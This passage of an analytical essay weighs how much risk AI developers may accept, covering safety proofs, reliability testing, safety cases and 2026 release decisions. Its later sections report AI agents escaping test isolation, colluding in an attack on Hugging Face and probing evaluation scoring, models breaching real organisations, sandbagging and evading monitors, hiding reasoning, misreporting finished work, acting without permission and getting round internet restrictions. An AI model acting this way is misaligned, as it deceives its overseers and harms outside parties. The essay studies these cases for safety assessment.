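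An older dispute concerns whether developers should have to prove that a system is safe. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to a view he attributed to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had helped to found. The view was roughly that an advanced AI built without a provably friendly design would probably improve very quickly to superhuman levels, with values that leave no place for people. Goertzel agreed that advanced AI might threaten human existence and that the conclusion made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept the premises and had found no clear argument for them. He doubted that a proof could cover a real machine, since even the laws of physics it relied on might need revision. He preferred to build early systems and develop a theory by studying them.

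In an online forum discussion of Goertzel's post, some people argued about whether a superhuman AI would want to keep humans around. One suggested that it would gain from trading with humans even if it were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Others replied that this holds only if the stronger party can't turn its trading partner into something more productive.

Goertzel's objection to the certainty rule is strong, but it doesn't show that building advanced AI is safe enough. Even someone who gives the premises of Goertzel's opponents only a 5% chance of being true is estimating a risk hundreds of times the 0.01% threshold. Experimenting while the systems are weak is a sensible way to reduce that uncertainty, and the stakes-scaled rule allows it. But researchers may eventually reach a system whose failure people would not survive.

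### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, raise a stranger possibility, that delaying a disaster could make it worse. Someone is watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because a fall now would break a few bones, whereas a fall from higher up would kill her.

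Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
- The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the result to be.
- Safety measures increase the power that one expects AI to have by then.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

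Safety measures could increase the expected damage by delaying a failure until it would do more harm. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by half every year as the system becomes more powerful. If the chance of failure is 50% in each year until the system fails, the expected damage is 2 units. If safety measures reduce the annual chance to 40%, the expected damage rises to 4 units.

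One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because safety measures rely on fallible people and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Another reply is to limit the damage from a disaster instead of preventing it. They accept that this can help, just as handles fixed to the rock might help a climber both to climb and to break a fall. But they expect such measures to fall behind as systems become more powerful, because damage is much easier to cause than to undo.

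Looking only at the first failure is also a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack would then be the much deadlier one on the town. They reply that AI may be different, because a smaller early disaster might lead people to protect themselves against larger ones.

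The argument's weakest assumption is that nobody can stop the system from growing more powerful. Developers decide how powerful to make their systems. If they stopped increasing the system's power after the third year in the calculation above, the expected damage would be about 1.4 without the safety measures and 1.6 with them, and the measures would also give people longer to enjoy the benefits. So the argument supports limiting power at least as well as it supports abandoning safety work. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the argument's possible consequences. The argument is still a good warning about measures that make a system reliable enough to expand but don't limit the damage when it finally fails.

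### Slowing down alone or together

Amodei proposed something like limiting power in September 2026, though he wanted to slow progress, not stop it. Whether a company should hold back depends heavily on whether others do too. For example, holding back could be riskier than releasing if the company's system has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, but rivals have a 1% chance of causing a disaster unless the company releases first.

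| What happens | Expected value for everyone |
|---|---|
| The company releases its system | −49 |
| The company holds back alone | −100 |
| The company and its rivals all hold back | 0 |

With these numbers, a company can refuse to stop alone and still want an agreement under which everyone stops, without contradicting itself. Suppose rivals cause no disaster if they keep to the agreement and pose the full 1% danger if they break it. Holding back is then better than releasing as long as the chance that they keep to it is above about 51%. But these numbers again assume that releasing the system would remove the danger from rivals. If it would not, the company should hold back even if no one else does.

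Amodei's plan combines restraint that a company can adopt alone with restraint that depends on agreement. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, whatever other companies did. In the plan's other two steps, companies in democratic countries would first agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then governments, including authoritarian ones, would reach an agreement.

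OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators the same day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* So a company that acts alone can sometimes change what its rivals do. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this happens. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and the companies then become more interested in those practices. However, companies may find it easier to copy a promise than to keep it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

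The second essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a newly trained, more capable model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants a law that would set this period at 60 to 90 days for all leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he calls Anthropic's own measures experiments and says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

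Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time such measures would gain. In his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, partly because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping the 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day period would postpone it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that delaying one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay.

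Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. His plan uses a pause by one side to test whether the other will join, instead of assuming the answer.

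Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. Only the first reason depends on rivals, so if Amodei would still oppose a pause, his argument rests on the benefits and his confidence in safety, and the ordinary threshold applies to it.

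People also disagree about how close the rivals are. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay, reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *America First* claims that only the United States can produce a model at the frontier, and asks whether the country could slow down without an agreement. A longer lead makes a pause less risky and weakens the usual argument against one, since someone who says that China is too far behind to catch up can't also use China as a reason to hurry.

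An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's proposed speed limit with the Cold War treaties that limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but a government would have to let them in. When that essay was published, neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed keen. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

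American companies may not even be free to agree among themselves to hold back, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal under which developers would stop work when a model showed dangerous capabilities, identified this as a particular obstacle. It set out four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. A legal requirement avoids the competition-law problem and also binds companies that would not have volunteered.

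Some politicians want to go further. After the second essay appeared, Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Either proposal would work as coordinated restraint only if it covered developers abroad. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the same point about Amodei's preference for working with democracies first, since a catastrophic loss of control would not stop at their borders.

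Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, supported Amodei's first essay but expected research to continue at the same speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is the easiest kind of restraint for a company to adopt alone, because it can keep pace with its rivals in private. But withholding capabilities does not prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

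## Can testing and safety arguments for AI systems meet the standard?

A threshold is useful only if a developer can show that a system is below it. The most direct evidence is a long run of tests in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose the system fails in a fraction *f* of its uses, and the tests are independent and representative of real use. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *f* is higher. So after *n* tests without a failure, the developer can put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

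| Standard | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release, in the example | about 0.003 | about 1,000 |
| Full release, in the example | about 0.00007 | about 42,000 |
| Price's rate for commercial flights | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

The 95% confidence level is a choice of the kind Rudner described. At 99%, full release needs about 65,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the 95% requirement from 42,000 trials to about 67,000. If the developer fixes the fault, the earlier trials were, strictly speaking, of a different system.

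In the release example, *p* is the chance that the release leads to disaster, so each trial must represent a whole release, and 42,000 test conversations are far too few. If customers will use the system a million times and any one use could cause the disaster, the failure rate per use must be below about 7 in 100 billion. Showing that would take 42 billion clean trials.

### Software too reliable to test

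Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because the most critical computers on an aircraft may be allowed no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check this by testing. A computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies.

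A quicker method is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement, but failures become rarer as the program improves, so the next bug takes longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

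The calculation gives a much shorter test time for a system that seldom has to act. If the system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious problem for AI systems that write long programs or carry out research. A computer can generate the work overnight, but people may need weeks to make sure it contains nothing dangerous.

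Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other kinds of evidence, such as backup systems and good engineering practice. Each could support only limited confidence, and even combined they often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications needed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that fast, cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether people could trust the simulation and the procedure for judging its results. A billion trials with no detected failure would not remove a 1 in 1,000 chance that this procedure can't recognise the failure that matters.

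Other writers had said that the two researchers set a fixed limit on the reliability one can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The researchers replied that they had set no such limit, since what one can show depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Some practitioners would rather drop the numbers, which they think tempt people to delude themselves. But people who recommend different safety practices disagree about which would lead to fewer accidents, and it is hard to see how they could settle that without estimating accident rates.

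### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a graded version of the certainty rule's "wholly correct". They call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. A perfect system can still have minor flaws, such as a slow menu. A system that matches its specification may not be perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Engineers can estimate the probability that a system is perfect, even though they can't be certain.

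The idea came out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was faultless, so the main system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have had no design faults.

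The chance that two ordinary programs both fail can't be found by multiplying their failure rates, because a situation that defeats one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the chance that the backup is imperfect instead of its failure rate. Let *a* be the chance that the main system fails when needed, and *b* the chance that the backup is imperfect. They assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does, which is the worst case. Whether the backup has a flaw depends on its design, not on the particular demand, so if *a* and *b* are known, a failure of the main system is no evidence of a flaw in the backup. The chance that both fail on a given demand is therefore at most *a* × *b*.

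They then add a chance, *c*, that a shared mistake disables both systems. With *a* at 1 in 1,000, *b* at 1 in 100 and *c* at 1 in 100,000, the total chance that both fail is about 1 in 50,000. Half of that comes from *c*, which improving either system would not reduce.

An emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 illustrates a shared mistake. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was generating the right pump commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. The aircraft's warning system ignored alarms from a separate fuel monitor unless both fuel computers had failed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the underlying error was the engineers' mistaken idea of how to tell whether a fuel computer was working properly. Testing each component against its own requirements would probably not have found this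 error.

The worst-case assumption about the backup suits an AI system that searches for weaknesses in its restraints, as long as the system can't create new flaws in the backup.

The risk grows over many demands, though. Leaving shared mistakes aside, the example gives a 0.001% chance that both systems fail on a single demand. The chance of at least one joint failure is about 0.6% over 1,000 demands and nearly 1% over 10,000. It approaches *b* because the main system will eventually fail and, if the backup has a flaw, expose it. When one failure is enough for a disaster, the long-run risk therefore depends on whether the backup has any fatal flaw. The certainty rule is right to aim for a backup without one, even though it requires an impossible level of assurance.

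Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *b* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple components that engineers have analysed thoroughly. In the release example, even 1 in 10,000 is slightly too high for full release if the system will be used indefinitely.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Because no single test is enough, engineers in several industries assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The main claim is supposed to follow from several sub-claims taken together, and each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or on evidence.

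*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses the example of a claim that a testing process is sound. It has three sub-claims: the method for judging the results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software people will use. Even if all three are true, the main claim follows only if nothing else could make the process unsound. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write down this condition as a "side claim" and support it with its own evidence, so that it doesn't remain an unexamined assumption.

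Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Suppose engineers checked their method for judging test results against the previous version of the software. That looks like strong support. But if the requirements have changed since then, a method that is wrong about the new requirements could have passed the same check. One common measure of the weight of evidence *e* for a claim *c* is

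[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)].

The weight of a piece of evidence equals 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is just as likely when the claim is false. If a dangerous system would pass a test 90% of the time and a safe one always would, a pass has a weight of only about 0.05 as evidence that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt an argument. A defeater may show that some evidence is too weak for its claim, or it may be evidence that the claim is false. An argument is indefeasible if the people making it have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They don't have to be certain, since some doubts will always remain, but people must know what these doubts are, examine them, and consciously decide to accept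 them.

This standard is easier to satisfy than the certainty rule in one respect, since people may act despite a known doubt, but it is still severe. An argument is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, did not realize that their assumption about lithium-7 was open to doubt. Nobody can prove that a search has found every doubt, so in practice the standard can only require that a thorough search has found no more. To help people search more honestly, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also writing a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe.

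*Assurance 2.0* is a general method that others have applied to AI. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects without support, along with every claim above it, including the claim that the system is safe. Any probabilities attached to those claims are meaningless until people either refute the defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. This prevents a developer from outweighing one unfavourable finding with 50 favourable ones. However, the developer can still accept that finding as a residual doubt, and the method doesn't specify how serious an accepted doubt may be.

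### Six assumptions in an AI safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The simplest argument is that the system isn't capable of causing one, even without any restrictions. In their template, a red team (a group that looks for ways to make the system do harm) thinks of ways to cause a catastrophe and designs proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that require the same abilities. If the system can't do the exercises, it presumably can't do the real thing. For this to work, all of the following must be true:

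- The red team has identified strategies that users or the system itself could follow to cause a catastrophe.
- A system that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies either.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after extra training to do them.
- That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The system will stay incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
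- The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the system are.

If these assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one was false. The system might still be safe, but if a flawed argument left a 1% chance of disaster, the overall risk would be about 0.26%, barely low enough for limited release.

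Clymer and colleagues consider the assumption about the red team's skill hard to justify, because users can combine a model with other software in ways that no tester has tried. The assumption that the system will stay incapable is similarly weak because it is a prediction about work that other people haven't done yet. A safety case of this kind therefore needs an expiry date.

As systems become more capable, developers have to rely on other arguments. One is that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe but its restrictions would prevent it from doing so. To test this, the red team assumes that the system is following its best available plan to do harm and tries to show that the plan fails. Another argument is that the system could do harm but reliably behaves well. The last resort is to rely on assessments by other AI systems that people have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues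 rated 16 arguments for practicality, for the most confidence each could provide, and for how well each would apply to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

They also suggested 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, which they defined roughly as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They wanted lower limits for worse outcomes. The release example shows why, since 0.1% is about 14 times too high for full release there.

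A more basic criticism comes from engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and power stations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the traditional method requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI. Without that understanding, tests alone can't justify very high confidence. A safety case for an aircraft can cite both test results and the reasons the design should work, but for an AI model, many of those reasons are missing.

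In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby object that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they regard as the opposite of what is required. They want engineers to make the whole system dependable instead of trying to prove that the model inside it is. Sizewell B illustrates this approach, since its safety didn't depend on anyone believing that 100,000 lines of code were faultless.

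That advice works best where a simple device can detect danger. A reactor's backup system has to detect when a few measurements go out of range. A simple device that detects a subtle flaw in a program or a misleading piece of research is much harder to build, so when a model writes programs or does research, its developer still needs some argument about the model itself.

Safety cases are also biased, because the company that wants to release the system usually writes them. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review "risk cases", which argue the other side, as in a trial. A risk case is a form of countercase, with the advantage that someone other than the developer could write it. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

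### Are the trials independent and representative?

The 3/*n* bound requires both, and independence is easy to lose. Suppose a developer runs 42,000 tests, using 100 rewordings of each of 420 situations, and the system responds to each situation the same way regardless of wording. The developer has in effect run 420 trials, so the upper bound is about 0.7% instead of 0.007%.

Representative trials are even harder to achieve. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) distinguishes two problems with training samples, and both apply equally to tests. The samples may come from different conditions than those in which people will use the system, or they may come from the right conditions but include few or no rare situations. For instance, testers who look for ways to make a model misbehave may put in far less effort than millions of users will between them. Testers also can't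 risk a real disaster to find out whether a system would cause one, so they have to use an imitation of the situation.

Varshney also describes a common safeguard in which the system passes a case to a person when it isn't confident of the answer. But he warns that the system's confidence means little in situations unlike anything in its training data. He recommends always sending unusual cases to a person, however confident the system appears.

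A valve behaves the same way on a test bench as in a power station, but an AI system may recognise that it is being tested. If an unsafe system recognises its tests and behaves well during them, it is as likely to pass as a safe one, so a clean record is no evidence of safety.

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 1% chance that the system is unsafe. Suppose too that safe systems always pass, that some unsafe systems would recognise every test and pass, and that the other unsafe systems would all fail.

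| Share of unsafe systems that would pass every test | Chance that a system is unsafe after passing | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 0.00005 | Full release |
| 10% | about 0.001 | Limited release |
| 50% | about 0.005 | Hold back |

Full release is the best option only if the share is below about 0.7%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind makes no difference, because the systems that remain would pass those too. The developer would need another kind of evidence, such as tests that the system can't distinguish from real use or a way to examine what happens inside it.

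The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence that current systems can recognise tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the OpenAI agents responsible and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. A system can hardly try to learn how a test is scored without having registered, in some sense, that there is a test.

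This undermines the assumption that the system treats a test like any other task, so a developer who wants to use the 3/*n* bound now has to argue for that assumption. It doesn't establish the share in the table, because these agents behaved badly during a test, whereas the worry is about systems that behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

### Test environments that were not isolated

The same attack showed that a more basic assumption, that the agents were isolated, was false. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they reached outside it. According to METR, the agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing 1,200 agents that can communicate also provides far fewer than 1,200 independent trials.

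The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). As in the laboratory example, someone watching the traffic is supposed to stop such a run, but whatever monitoring OpenAI had in July didn't do so in time.

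Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. It had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The false assumption was that the tests could affect only practice targets. Checking ought to catch a configuration mistake, so better checking would have helped, as the certainty rule recommends. But because the company runs many tests, a plan that was safe only if nobody made such a mistake was a poor one.

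Both companies cut back work whose safety had come into doubt. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A pause limits the harm while people look for the fault, but the companies still need separate evidence that the isolation will hold when the work resumes.

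Two incidents can't establish a failure rate without a count of the tests that stayed isolated. But if each company had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure during the year, the chance that both would have one was 1 in a million. Even allowing for the other companies where failures could have made the news instead, it is hard to believe that each company's chance was as low as 1 in 1,000. Any safety case that assumes isolation should now justify that assumption.

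The incidents also damage the argument from inability, because a developer can't claim that a model is incapable of breaking into real organisations after it has done so. The developer has to argue instead that restrictions will stop it, and isolation is one of the most natural restrictions to cite.

Varshney's example of a safer approach is to build an airship without hydrogen instead of adding equipment to keep the hydrogen from igniting. Keeping real passwords off a test network likewise removes some of the danger. But a test of dangerous hacking ability has to include that ability, so the test itself carries a risk. If each trial had a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous escape, the 42,000 trials needed to justify full release would together have about a 4% chance of causing the disaster they were meant to rule out.

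## Which rules do AI developers and governments follow when they decide on release?

AI companies decide whether to release a model using written policies, which list dangerous capabilities and the protection a company must have for each one before it trains or releases a model with that capability. These policies broadly follow the stakes-scaled rule, using a model's capabilities as a proxy for the possible loss. But this general approach doesn't settle how much protection is enough, or what to do when tests can't show which capabilities a model has.

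### When a company cannot rule out a danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

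OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. Although it had not established that Astra was Critical, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing.

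Here a company applies the precautionary principle to itself. In Manson's terms, the damage condition is a severe cyberattack, the knowledge condition is that tests can't exclude the capability, and the remedy is tighter security. Such a weak knowledge condition is reasonable because the remedy did little harm compared with the danger. In the worked example, a year's delay meant a loss of 0.01, so a month's delay would lose a little under 0.001. The disaster would lose 10,000, so a month of precautions is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 12 million chance of preventing it.

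OpenAI had earlier described a milder version of the same practice, planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

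In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed to the delay, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's possible Critical status as reasons for urgency. OpenAI might have tightened security after discovering that its agents had attacked another company, even without a written rule.

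By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's experts gave the model a widely used browser to attack and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though it could have cited that last result to justify the lower level.

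OpenAI was less cautious about biology. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for the High level. Two of these tests may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High. Astra exceeded none of the thresholds on four other tests for the Critical level, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

But a model that falls short of a threshold may still be dangerous. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. It also says the thresholds for three of the four tests are difficult to set, and it chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. On the remaining test, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package their contents, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold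 of 0.600. Lowering that threshold by 12% would have changed the result. Astra missed the other thresholds by much more, so OpenAI may well be right. But its reasoning put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was dangerous, whereas in cybersecurity it had put the burden on the claim that the model was safe.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This also makes low scores harder to trust. The finding doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted, but a company can rule out a capability only if it would notice a model hiding it.

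### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The required safeguards scale with the stakes, but the framework sets no numerical risk threshold. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, and its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. Outside organisations tested the model, but OpenAI's leaders, whose company would earn money from the release, decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

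The release combined two options from the worked example, since it was close to a full release for most purposes but a limited one for advanced hacking. OpenAI planned to give the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests with ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a working demonstration of an attack. With Daybreak Blue access it completed 92% of them, but it fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of cybersecurity requests.

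Releasing some of a model's abilities and restricting others can preserve most of the benefit while removing much of the danger, but only if the restrictions hold. To make them hold, OpenAI relied on error tolerance, with several layers of safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, separate classifiers look for harmful requests and answers that get past the refusals, and another system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. On tests designed to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in 12 still got past the first layer.

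As the earlier arithmetic showed, additional layers help much less if the same cause can disable them all. For biology, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they would be less likely to fail together. OpenAI acknowledges gaps in its monitoring of Astra's own behaviour. The monitoring runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it can't automatically pause some kinds of request. This layer was also weaker for Astra than for its less dangerous predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

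OpenAI's case for release also relied on the model behaving better. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. If there had been 100 such trials, seeing no failures would still have been compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, even if the model did not recognise the test.

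OpenAI accepted more false alarms in return. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI plans to adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is sensible if the safeguards become more accurate. But one would also expect commercial pressure to loosen a rule here, because customers complain about false alarms and nobody sees the attacks that the safeguards prevent.

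### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two respects, in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

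This was a clearer case of safety evidence changing a decision, since OpenAI had planned to release the model and then did not. The cancellation also helped a competitor, if Mowshowitz is right that it left Anthropic's newest model in a strong position. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. A model that misleads its users is both unsafe and a bad product, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

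Jain's reasons are comparisons between the new model and the previous one. Comparing models is much easier than estimating a probability of disaster, and it prevents a company from getting steadily more careless. But it is not enough for a stakes-scaled rule. A new model that is just as likely as the last to exceed its instructions, but can do ten times as much damage, passes the comparison even though the expected loss is ten times as large. The risk also adds up over a series of equally risky models, as in the example of a thousand releases.

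OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model, so it postponed using that work rather than abandoning it. The cancellation was separate from the training pause OpenAI had announced the week before, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

### Asking for evidence before training

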